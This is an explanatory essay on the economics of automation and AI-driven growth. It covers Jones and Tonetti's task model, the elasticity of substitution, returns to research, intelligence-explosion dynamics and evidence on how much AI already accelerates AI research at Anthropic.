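When a task switches from people to machines, both options cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. If only the switch counts as automation, then automation has contributed zero to growth. The benefit comes afterwards, because the task now improves at the pace of machines instead of people. Jones and Tonetti compare this to asking how much growth comes from new companies. Very little does if Google counts as new only in its first year, but nearly all of it does if every company founded since 1900 counts as new.

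Their main equation splits up the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more capital and labour don't explain:

TFP growth = b + s_K(m − h)

Here m is the rate at which machines get better at the tasks they do, h is the corresponding rate for people, and s_K is capital's share of income. The baseline b is h plus the rate of any improvement that affects all tasks equally. The second term is the extra growth from using machines that improve faster than people.

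To separate the two terms, Jones and Tonetti use the fact that automation concentrates workers on fewer tasks, which raises measured labour productivity. In US private business, this measure, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year from 1950 to 2023. With x at 1.7% and σ at 0.3, automation accounts for 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4% a year, which leaves a baseline of at most −0.1%. Since TFP grew by 1.2% a year and capital's share averaged 35%, machines must have improved faster than people by at least 3.6 percentage points a year.

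These are bounds because of the assumption that the tasks machines take over use at least as much labour as the average remaining human task. Jones and Tonetti defend it with Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find hard, such as complex mathematics, tends to be easy for machines, while what people find easy, such as walking and seeing, tends to be hard for machines. Machines would then tend to take over the tasks that take people the most effort.

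Task models also explain why the measured productivity of capital fell by 1% a year in the standard data between 1950 and 2023, even though personal computers were invented and widely adopted in that period. In these models, machines can improve rapidly while measured productivity falls, because automation spreads the same capital over more tasks.

#### Asking a language model

No statistical agency records what share of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used Deep Research, a tool in OpenAI's ChatGPT that searches for sources and writes reports, to estimate it. They first had it list many essential tasks in each sector that people could do in principle and that existed both in 1950 and today. They then used it to estimate how far machines had taken over each task in various years, and the average over all tasks gave the automated share. For private business, this share was 33% in 1950,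 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

The method is hard to check. For instance, the instructions for the motor vehicle industry include a leftover request to consider "the fraction of farms" that had automated a task. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key weak link in their results. They plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary.

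#### Freezing automation in 1950

Jones and Tonetti ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving at their actual pace but had taken over no more tasks after 1950. In US private business, at least 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. Machines would have become extremely good at a third of the tasks, and the products of those tasks would have become very cheap. Capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing instead of reaching 42%, and the growth gained from better machines would have shrunk with it.

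The losses are smaller for individual industries, partly because most of those calculations don't freeze automation until 1987. They are 57% for motor vehicles, 50% for retail trade and for software, and 20% for computers. With automation frozen in 1950, agriculture would have lost 28%.

The 87% figure is sensitive to the inputs. It becomes 57% if σ is 0.1 and 134% if σ is 0.5. The 134% would mean that productivity would have fallen without further automation. The automation rate matters even more. If the true rate is half ChatGPT's estimate, the baseline accounts for 1.1 of the 1.2 points of TFP growth, and the minimum lead of machines over people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The conclusion that automation drove most of postwar growth therefore depends on ChatGPT's estimate being right to well within a factor of two. Jones and Tonetti also assume that machines would have improved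 just as fast if firms could not have put them to new uses, though they acknowledge that research would probably have shifted.

### What infinitely productive AI would add

The same model gives a simple formula for the effect of AI on output. Suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at some group of tasks, which currently account for a share s of GDP, and that nothing else changes. Divide all tasks into this group, with output Y₁ and weight a₁, and the rest, with output Y₀ and weight a₀:

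Y^ρ = a₁Y₁^ρ + a₀Y₀^ρ

In competitive markets, each group's share of GDP equals its share of this sum, so the second term is (1 − s)Y^ρ. If Y₁ becomes infinite and ρ is negative, the first term drops to zero. The new level of output, Y′, then satisfies

Y′^ρ = (1 − s)Y^ρ

and because 1/ρ is −σ/(1 − σ), the gain is

Y′/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti apply this to software, which makes up about 2% of GDP, and to cognitive work. Workers receive around two thirds of GDP, and the calculation assumes that half of this pays for tasks someone could do remotely on a computer, so s is one third for cognitive work. With their σ of 0.3, infinitely productive AI in all of these tasks would raise output by (3/2)^(0.3/0.7) − 1, which is about 19%, though they report 18%.

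Other models use a higher elasticity. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from the research institute Epoch AI, uses a value of 0.61, with a range up to 0.83, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The table shows how much the elasticity matters.

| σ | Gain from infinite software (2% of GDP) | Gain from infinite cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
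| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 50% |
| 0.61 | 3.2% | 89% |
| 0.83 | 10% | 620% |

With an elasticity of one, the gain would be infinite in both columns.

"Nothing else changes" is a strong condition because it means that the people who used to do the cognitive work contribute nothing afterwards. If they all moved into the remaining human tasks and were as good at them as the people already there, those tasks would have twice as much labour. The gain would then be about 48% with σ at 0.3, and about 157% with σ at 0.61. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes time, so the earlier figures, which assume nobody moves, are a better guide to the immediate effect. The figures that assume everyone moves are closer to what might happen over a generation. Neither set includes the extra capital that a richer economy would build.

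### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy that spends part of its output on research, because we can learn little about growth from a one-time gain. Research produces ideas that improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks. That raises output, which funds more research. They call this loop a flywheel and simulate it at two speeds.

In the first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern in US private business, where machines have improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with steady growth. In the second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 percentage points. Growth starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches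 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people.

History can't settle whether such tasks exist, so each simulation has three versions:

- Machines eventually do everything. Production becomes an AK economy with improving machines, and growth explodes.
- People always do the last 3% of tasks. Growth speeds up for a while and then falls to the rate at which people themselves improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year.
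- The share of human tasks shrinks towards zero without ever getting there. In this case capital's share of income stays near 36%, and growth may or may not explode.

If AI follows past patterns, the three versions are indistinguishable for about 75 years. What happens to the last few tasks has little effect while people still do a substantial share of all tasks.

The figures have changed between versions, though growth in the slow case has remained slow in all of them. In that case, output was 19% higher by 2060 in the January draft and 13% higher in the March version. For the fast case, which Jones calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", the March version gives growth of just under 10% by 2040, and his slides from May give 13%.

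#### Why the acceleration is slow

The strength of the flywheel is given by Φ, the percentage by which output per person eventually rises when research spending rises by 1%, counting the extra automation and capital that follow. Growth explodes when Φ is above one, even with a constant population, just as it does when the exponent in the equation for hyperbolic growth is above one. Jones and Tonetti calculate a Φ of 0.95 for the private business simulation and 2.06 for the computer simulation.

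With Φ below one, growth in output per person eventually settles at

Φn/(1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. For a Φ of 0.95 and population growth of 1%, that is 19% a year, which is hardly business as usual. But the economy takes far longer than a century to get there, because a flywheel this close to one builds up speed very slowly. The long-run figure is also fragile. A Φ of 0.9 would give 9%, and a Φ of 1 would give no limit at all.

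Jones and Tonetti show how Φ relates to quantities that can be estimated:

Φ ≈ (h + x/(1 − σ))/g

where g is the initial growth of total output, 3% a year. With h at 0.5%, x at 1.7% and σ at 0.3, this gives 0.98, close to the exact 0.95. With an x of 4%, as in the computer industry, it gives 2.07. The formula also shows how near the slow simulation is to the dividing line. If everything else stays the same, Φ passes one when σ reaches about 0.32, and at GATE's 0.61 it is about 1.6. A full recalibration would change other numbers too, so these are only rough indications, but they suggest that Jones and Tonetti's evidence can't rule out an eventual explosion. What it supports better is a slow start.

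Even in the explosive simulation, output takes about 40 years to become infinite. The formula for hyperbolic growth gives 23 years, with growth starting at 4.2% and a Φ of 2.06. The full simulation takes longer because the economy's weak links slow growth at first.

### The evidence on the elasticity

Much depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, but nobody has measured it directly for the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti instead rely on studies of the elasticity between capital and labour. Sebastian Gechert and colleagues reviewed these studies and argue for an average of 0.3. More recently, Alwyn Young found 0.4 to 0.5, and Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval found 0.5 to 0.7.

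Jones and Tonetti argue that all of these estimates are upper limits on σ. When wages rise, a firm can both rebalance its tasks and hand some of them to machines. The elasticity between capital and labour captures both responses, but σ captures only the rebalancing. Other models of AI and growth use task elasticities between 0.5 and 0.67, which, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, draw on the same kind of estimates. If Jones and Tonetti are right, those values are probably somewhat high.

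Computers' share of income also suggests that computing is a poor substitute for other inputs. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, so if computing were a good substitute, its share of income should keep rising. In US private business, that share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Prices fell faster than use grew, as one would expect with σ below one. This is good evidence about computers as people have used them so far, but weaker evidence about AI that can do new kinds of work, because new uses for computers would raise their share of income even if σ stayed low.

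Another problem with applying any of these estimates to AI is that they come from fairly small changes in wages and prices, while the calculations above involve enormous ones. The elasticity need not stay constant over such a range. Suppose AI can easily replace people in some parts of a job and not at all in others. AI and people would look like good substitutes while AI took over the easy parts, but after that, adding more AI would achieve almost nothing. An elasticity estimated from the early stage would badly overstate the later gains.

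### Whether the weak links will last

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) accepts the model as a way of measuring past growth but doubts it will change the minds of people who expect AI to transform the economy. He notes that a growth economist could have written the model ten years ago, apart from its calibration.

One of Coey's objections is that ideas in the model improve machines at all tasks in the same fixed pattern, whereas real companies would have strong reasons to direct research at whatever is holding production back. The model supports this objection, since most of the income in it goes to the weak links. If research could be aimed at them, the last tasks might be automated much faster than the historical trend suggests. But companies have always had this incentive, and the measured automation rate of 1.7% a year already reflects it. His objection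 is stronger if AI makes research on the difficult tasks easier than it used to be, and he does argue that AI could change the basic relationship between research and new ideas.

Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a separate kind of labour that investment can increase. This would change little by itself, because machines in the model can already replace people in any task at which they are productive enough. The effect would depend on how good the digital workers are at the tasks that remain. A related suggestion, letting AI make people more productive at their own tasks, could make more difference. Jones and Tonetti's model doesn't include this effect. If a nurse or an electrician gets more done with an AI assistant, productivity rises in the weak links even though people still do those tasks. Coey adds that the model has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and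 he concedes that proposing extensions is much easier than building them.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) instead disputes the automation rate. Jones and Tonetti list some tasks that they expect people to keep doing for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The blogger expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth depends on, and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. This forecast depends on general-purpose robots. The blogger argues that once they can do ordinary physical work as well as a typical person, σ will no longer matter much, because the remaining weak links won't be tasks that need people.

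This follows from the model, in which growth also explodes once machines can do everything. Whether it happens by 2040 depends on robots, and can't be determined from the historical data. The blogger bases the forecast on how quickly AI has been mastering longer computer tasks and assumes that physical work will follow the same pattern. That assumption is the least certain step in the argument, since most of the slow tasks on Jones and Tonetti's list involve handling objects or looking after people. The blogger does expect weak links to keep limiting growth after 2030, but mostly in areas like energy supply.

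## Research as a second feedback loop

Most of the models so far take the rate of technical progress as given, but people also produce better technology through research. Every factory in the world can use a better lathe design at once, unlike a particular lathe, which only one factory can use at a time. Economists call ideas non-rival for this reason.

An economy that doubles its machines and workers can double its output by running a second copy of everything with its existing designs. If its technology also improves, output more than doubles, so returns to scale are increasing. By the earlier rule for accumulable inputs, growth would then be hyperbolic if investment could increase machines, workers and ideas, provided that new ideas did not become too hard to find.

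### More people, more ideas

For most of history workers were in effect an accumulable input, because more food meant more surviving children. Michael Kremer built a model on this in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Better technology raises output, population grows until income per person falls back to subsistence, and the larger population has more ideas. If each person is equally likely to come up with an improvement that everyone can use, technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the population L. Population keeps pace with technology, so

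dL/dt ∝ L²

This is hyperbolic growth with a Φ of 2, very nearly the curve that von Foerster fitted in 1960.

Kremer compared the model with estimates of world population over the last million years and found, according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, that the growth rate was roughly proportional to the number of people alive at the time. He also used a natural experiment, in which rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from Eurasia and Africa. By 1500, regions with more people had more advanced technology, with Eurasia and Africa first and Tasmania last. The model predicts that order, but there are only a handful of regions to compare, and they also differed in their crops, animals and climate.

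David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fitted a power law to estimates of world output, rather than population, since 10,000 BC. The fitted curve reaches infinity by 2047. Davidson explains that the data produce this result because growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%.

The ancient figures are weak evidence, however, because nobody counted the world's people or measured its output at the time. Scholars reconstruct early populations from scattered remains and records, and estimate early output largely by multiplying population by a guess at income per person. Kremer's and Roodman's series therefore share much of the same evidence, so their agreement adds little. The early estimates are also so far apart in time that it is hard to tell a smooth acceleration from a few sudden jumps, such as might follow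 the arrival of farming and of industry.

The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children, which Davidson dates to around 1880. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and is now below 1%, although there are now more than twice as many people to have ideas. Output growth also stopped accelerating, and has been roughly constant since 1900. A power-law curve that reaches infinity in 2047 implies growth seven times as fast in 2026 as in 1900, because its growth rate is inversely proportional to the years left before that date.

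Davidson argues that AI could restore the loop. If AI systems can replace people in both production and research, new ideas raise output, the extra output pays for more AI systems, and those systems produce more ideas. He also considers stagnation plausible. For about 80 years, steady growth in income has required an exponentially growing number of researchers, and that number will probably grow more slowly as population growth slows.

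### The research equation

The standard description of research goes back to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = cR^λ A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below one because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

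If R stays constant and β is positive, growth fades as A rises. To keep growth constant, R^λ must grow as fast as A^β, which gives

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

The ratio λ/β measures the returns to research. If it is one third, research effort that grows by 4% a year sustains technology growth of about 1.3% a year, and doubling the level of technology eventually takes eight times as much research effort.

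AI can change what determines R. Let A now be the efficiency of AI software, measured by how many AI researchers a given set of chips can run. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware C, then R = CA, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = cC^λ A^(λ−β)

Each improvement adds researchers but also makes the next improvement harder to find. The exponent λ represents the first effect, and β represents the second. If λ/β is greater than one, the extra researchers more than make up for the harder problems, and growth is hyperbolic. If the ratio equals one, growth is exponential, and if it is less than one, growth slows over time.

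The ratio λ/β determines whether software progress accelerates, but the speed depends on the difference between λ and β. Suppose efficiency is at first improving fast enough to double in about a year, and λ is 0.6. With a β of 0.5, λ/β is 1.2, each doubling takes 7% less time than the one before, and efficiency becomes infinite after about 14 years. With a β of 0.3, λ/β is 2 and this takes about 5 years. With a β of 0.75, λ/β is 0.8 and each doubling takes 11% longer than the last. Trammell and Korinek point out that the main estimates identify only the ratio, not whether both exponents are high or both are low. Even a reliable estimate of λ/β would therefore not determine how fast an explosion would be.

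This calculation assumes that the AI researchers don't become more intelligent, so *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the result a labour explosion. It treats the result as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers usually estimate λ/β by dividing the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. The estimates vary widely between fields.

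| Technology | λ/β | Range | Research effort needed to double it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 1/3 | – | 8 times |
| Whole economy, allowing for researchers' ability | 3/5 | – | 3.2 times |
| Chess software | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 2.3 times |
| AI efficiency, several measures combined | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 1.9 times |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 1.7 times |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 1.4 times |
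| Semiconductors | 5 | – | 1.15 times |

The one-third figure comes from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that the US needed more and more researchers to keep productivity growing at the same pace. Trammell and Korinek report a correction by Ekerdt and Wu, which raises the estimate to about three fifths. As research has drawn in a larger share of the population, the average ability of researchers has fallen, so a simple headcount overstates the growth in effort. The correction matters for AI because a company can add AI researchers without lowering their average ability, by running more copies of its best model.

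In semiconductors, chip efficiency has doubled roughly every 18 months, while the research workforce has grown a fifth as fast. The ratio of efficiency growth to research growth is therefore 5 if the industry did not benefit from research done elsewhere. Any benefit from advances in fields such as optics or materials would lower the ratio.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* collects estimates of λ/β for software. They fall on both sides of one, and most of their ranges include it. Both the numerator and the denominator are disputed. The paper's own estimate of 1.07 combines four measures of how fast AI efficiency improves, which range from about 9% a year to more than tripling each year. The lowest measure counts only improvements that help equally at any scale. It is low because most of the gains between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that help more with larger computations.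 On that measure alone, λ/β would be about 0.1.

Research effort is just as hard to measure. The estimate of 1.07 is based on staff numbers at leading AI companies, which have grown about 2.4-fold a year. Counting the computing power used in experiments as part of research effort lowers the ratio to 0.8. Using research and engineering staff across the whole sector, which have grown by only about 23% a year, raises it to around 4. The inputs are too uncertain for these estimates to show whether the true value is above or below one.

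### Efficiency and capability

The research equation includes the number of researchers but not their ability. It implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. *Efficiency vs Capability* calls this implausible and applies the task model to AI research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much AI gets done on those tasks per unit of computing power. Better software raises both, while the numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed.

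For progress to keep accelerating, two ratios must both be above one:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

capability returns = rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. If only efficiency improves fast enough, the tasks that still need people become weak links. If only capability does, the same chips have to cover more tasks and the total amount of AI labour hardly grows.

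No public list shows which AI research tasks AI can do, so the paper estimates capability from time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. The paper attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to larger training runs. It uses the spread of task lengths in METR's tests to calculate that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work.

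Together, these figures imply that better software alone removes about two thirds of the remaining human research tasks every year. Jones and Tonetti's figure for all tasks in US private business was 1.7%. The resulting capability returns are 3.45, well above the 1.07 for efficiency. But the calculation depends on how work is distributed among long tasks, and only 15 of the timed tasks are longer than four hours. If the fit includes all tasks over one hour, the capability returns drop to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and a clearly defined scope, which much real research lacks.

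In 200,000 simulations that vary all the inputs, both ratios exceed one 49% of the time. The paper warns against reading this as a probability, because the data are too noisy and come from past AI development. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, since efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. The rate of efficiency progress also matters more than any other input. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

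### How long each round takes

These equations treat improvement as continuous, but an AI system has to finish an improvement before the next system can benefit from it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time one cycle of the loop takes the generation time. If the generation time never falls below some fixed minimum, only finitely many cycles fit into any finite period. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so output from the loop stays finite at every date, however large the improvements are.

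Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if generation times shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, they then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then fit into four years.

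A minimum generation time may not affect early growth, but it prevents efficiency from becoming infinite in a finite time. Suppose that AI software doubles in efficiency with each generation, that the first generation takes a year, and that each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. Without a minimum, efficiency becomes infinite after five years. If no generation can take less than a month, efficiency reaches about 4,000 times its starting level after 56 months and then doubles every month. Growth is exponential from that point, though people living through it would find it hard to distinguish from an explosion.

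How short the rounds can get depends on what AI is improving. Rewriting the instructions and tools around a model can take seconds, designing a better training run takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking process could take decades. The quick improvements affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so they would probably run out unless the slower ones also advanced. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore predicts that growth will speed up until the rounds stop getting shorter, continue at a fast exponential rate, and eventually level off.

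### Why automated research might not accelerate growth

An explosion in AI software would not by itself cause an explosion in the wider economy, where the estimated returns to research are much lower. Trammell and Korinek calculate that with software as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. If these virtual researchers doubled the world's research effort, returns of one third would eventually raise technology by 26%. That is a one-time gain, and lasting growth would need research effort to keep growing. It might for a while, since this computing capacity has doubled about every ten months. At that pace, even with returns of one third, technology could grow by about 30% a year for as long as the expansion lasted.

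Adding researchers also cannot speed up some research, because each experiment depends on the result of the one before. Trammell and Korinek describe models in which the growth rate approaches a ceiling as research effort increases. Automation would bring growth closer to the ceiling but could not raise it. They also give reasons why this problem might be smaller for AI than for people. A budget for human research has to be spent on separate people, who communicate slowly, while a budget for AI research can be spent on a single larger system. AI might also consider combinations of ideas too large for one person to hold in mind. The values of λ and β measured on human researchers could then both be too pessimistic for AI.

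AI experiments need computing power as well as researchers, and it is unclear whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two in two ways, and *Efficiency vs Capability* reports both results. When they counted all research computing, the elasticity was 2.58, which makes researchers and computing good substitutes. When they considered experiments at the scale of the largest current models, it was about zero. In that case, even a million extra AI researchers would add almost nothing without more chips. *Efficiency vs Capability* leaves computing for experiments out of its model, so its 49% does not account for this constraint.

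Other knowledge comes only from practical experience. AI systems have improved quickly partly because the internet already contained a vast amount of human knowledge. Trammell and Korinek suggest that further advances might require recording what people learn as they work. If so, technology can improve only as fast as the economy generates new experience, no matter how many virtual researchers there are.

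Faster research could weaken the incentive to pay for it. A company profits from a better process only until a competitor develops an even better one. If improvements arrived ever more quickly, these temporary monopolies would shrink towards nothing and companies would stop investing in research. Trammell and Korinek discuss an appendix by Aghion and colleagues in which innovation has two stages. In their model, AI speeds up one stage, which shortens the monopoly that rewards success in the other, and growth falls. The argument applies best to companies that earn their return by selling a better product. It is probably weaker for an AI company that uses each improvement in its own research, because the company gets part of its return before any competitor can respond.

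### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published an estimate of this share. According to Dunya News' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, and AI collaborated on more than 90%. The company divided the work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. It has not published the list or the individual ratings, so outsiders can't check the result.

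As a rough estimate from the task model, if 26% of research tasks needed no people and the staff moved to the rest, research capacity could rise by a factor of at most 2.2 with σ at 0.61, or 1.5 with σ at 0.3. The gain from those tasks is smaller than this estimate because people still supervise the work that Claude leads, but AI's help with the other tasks also raises capacity.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides more direct evidence. METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the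 current acceleration to AI assistance.

The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A speed-up seems likely, but its size is much less certain, particularly for research without clear right answers.

A given increase in researchers' productivity brings a smaller increase in overall progress, because experiments and computing power don't speed up to match. Anthropic has estimated that doubling overall progress would take productivity gains about ten times as large as those it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean roughly a 40-fold speed-up of research labour, which it considers far too high. Redwood's own guess is about fivefold, and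 it reads a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as implying about eightfold. The productivity gain that staff already report would nearly double the pace of progress if the fivefold figure is right, but would help only modestly if the 40-fold figure is.

Staff reports are a poor measure. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) noted that it is difficult to get calibrated answers from surveys of this kind. It also criticised the report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating all of it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become a weak link at Anthropic, constraining output as Claude writes more code.

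AI progress can also accelerate for reasons other than automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Lorica notes that other factors probably mattered more than AI assistance at Anthropic in late 2025.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on the returns to research, and we can infer little about those returns from a doubled pace. Even with λ/β below one, automation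 could double the speed of progress for a time before harder problems gradually slowed it again.

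## When the investment and research loops combine

Investment has diminishing returns as long as machines need workers, and so does research as ideas get harder to find. But better technology makes additional machines worth building, and those machines can carry out research or generate the income to fund it. Growth can therefore accelerate even in an economy where each loop would slow down on its own.

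Two equations show when this happens. With a constant workforce, output is

Y = AK^α

and technology improves at the rate

growth rate of A = cK^ξ A^(−β)

The exponent α is the percentage rise in output from 1% more capital, β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and ξ measures how strongly research responds to capital. If machines do all the research, ξ equals λ, the exponent on research effort in the previous section. If they do half of it and the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is one, ξ equals λ/2.

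Suppose for now that capital stays proportional to output. Then K is proportional to AK^α, and solving for K gives

K ∝ A^(1/(1−α))

This is the amplification from the Solow model. Putting it into the research equation gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(ξ/(1−α) − β)

If the exponent is positive, every advance in technology makes the next one come faster, and growth is hyperbolic. The condition for this is

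ξ/(1−α) > β

If the two sides are equal, growth is exponential. If the left side is smaller, growth fades unless the population keeps growing.

Suppose machines do all the research and λ/β is one third, the simplest estimate for the whole economy. If α is also one third, a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises capital by 1.5%. The extra capital does more research, which raises technology by another 0.5%. The next round adds 0.25%, and the total gain in technology, including the initial 1%, approaches 2%. If α is 0.8 instead, the first 1% raises capital by 5% and technology by another 1.7%, and the next round adds 2.8%. The table gives the size of the second round for two estimates of λ/β.

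| Exponent on capital (α) | Next round after a 1% improvement, λ/β = 1/3 | Same, λ/β = 3/5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/2 | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| 2/3 | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| 0.8 | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| 0.9 | 3.3% | 6.0% |

If λ/β is one third, growth becomes hyperbolic once α exceeds two thirds. In competitive markets α is also capital's share of income, which is now about one third, so the share would have to double. If λ/β is instead three fifths, an estimate that allows for the falling average ability of researchers, the threshold is 40%, slightly below the 42% capital share that Jones and Tonetti report for US private business in 2023. Automating all research might therefore be enough for hyperbolic growth under the higher estimate, even if production stayed as it is, but the lower estimate would require a large change in production too.

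If machines could do all the work in production, α would be one, and any positive response of research to capital would make growth hyperbolic, no matter how quickly ideas became harder to find.

An economy can pass the line and still be centuries away from an explosion. Suppose λ is 0.6, β is 1.8, and technology grows by 1% a year at first. With α at 0.7, the exponent in the growth equation is only 0.2, and by the formula for hyperbolic growth, technology becomes infinite after 500 years. With α at 0.9, it takes 24 years. Both estimates are too short, because they assume capital always keeps up with output.

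### A proof without the shortcut

Capital grows at the rate eY/K − δ. In hyperbolic growth this rate rises without limit, so the ratio of output to capital, Y/K, must also rise without limit. The derivation above is therefore a shortcut, though it leads to the right condition.

Aghion and his co-authors stated this condition in 2019, but their proof contained an error. Jones (2026) reports in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* that Philip Trammell found the error and supplied a correct proof. Jones suspected a simpler proof existed, and in December 2025 he gave the problem to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which found one.

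The method is to measure capital and technology in units that absorb the diminishing returns. Let k = K^(1−α) and a = A^β. Leaving out depreciation, the two equations become

dk/dt = c₁a^n, with n = 1/β

da/dt = c₂k^m, with m = ξ/(1−α)

Dividing the second by the first and integrating shows that k^(m+1) and a^(n+1) eventually grow in proportion. Substituting for k then gives

da/dt ∝ a^(m(n+1)/(m+1))

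The exponent is above one exactly when mn is above one, which is the same condition as before. The product mn is the loop gain, the factor by which one trip around the loop multiplies an improvement. The second and third columns of the table show this number.

Depreciation doesn't change the threshold. It removes a fixed fraction of capital each year, while the fraction the loop adds rises as capital grows, so beyond some point the additions exceed the losses. Depreciation can delay that point.

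### Four sectors that share AI labour

In the two-equation model there is only one kind of technology, but returns to research differ enormously between fields. Davidson and colleagues therefore divide the economy into four sectors:

- Software research raises S, the number of AI workers that a given amount of computing power can run.
- Chip research raises H, the computing power that a given investment in chips provides.
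- General research raises A, the productivity of the rest of the economy.
- Production makes the output Y, part of which buys more chips and other capital.

The amount of AI labour is proportional to S × H × K, where K grows with output. All four sectors use this labour, and in each, AI does a share f of the tasks that workers used to do. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, so a 1% increase in AI labour raises a sector's labour input by f%.

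Tracing the effects of that 1% through the economy gives the condition for hyperbolic growth. Here, r is the returns to research, λ/β, in each field, and α is again capital's share of income.

A 1% increase in AI labour raises software research effort by f_S%, which eventually improves software by r_S f_S%. In the same way, chips improve by r_H f_H%. General technology improves by r_A f_A%, and investment then multiplies the effect on output by 1/(1−α), as in the Solow model. In production, the extra AI labour directly raises output by (1−α)f_Y%, because labour's tasks account for only 1−α of production. Investment multiplies this by 1/(1−α) too, so output rises by f_Y% in total.

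Better software, better chips and higher output each increase AI labour in proportion, so the four effects add up. If together they come to more than the original 1%, the next round is larger, and growth is hyperbolic:

r_S f_S + r_H f_H + r_A f_A/(1−α) + f_Y > 1

If AI does all general research and nothing else, this reduces to r_A/(1−α) > 1, the condition in the simpler model. The longer formula also allows a strong loop in one sector to make up for weak loops elsewhere. In their column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues express the condition in terms of money, with growth becoming explosive if every dollar spent on running AI eventually brings back more than a dollar of output.

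For software they set the returns to research at 1, and for chips at 5. General technology has returns of a little under one third, which become 0.53 after dividing by labour's share of income, about 60%. The condition is then

f_S + 5f_H + 0.53f_A + f_Y > 1

The thresholds follow directly.

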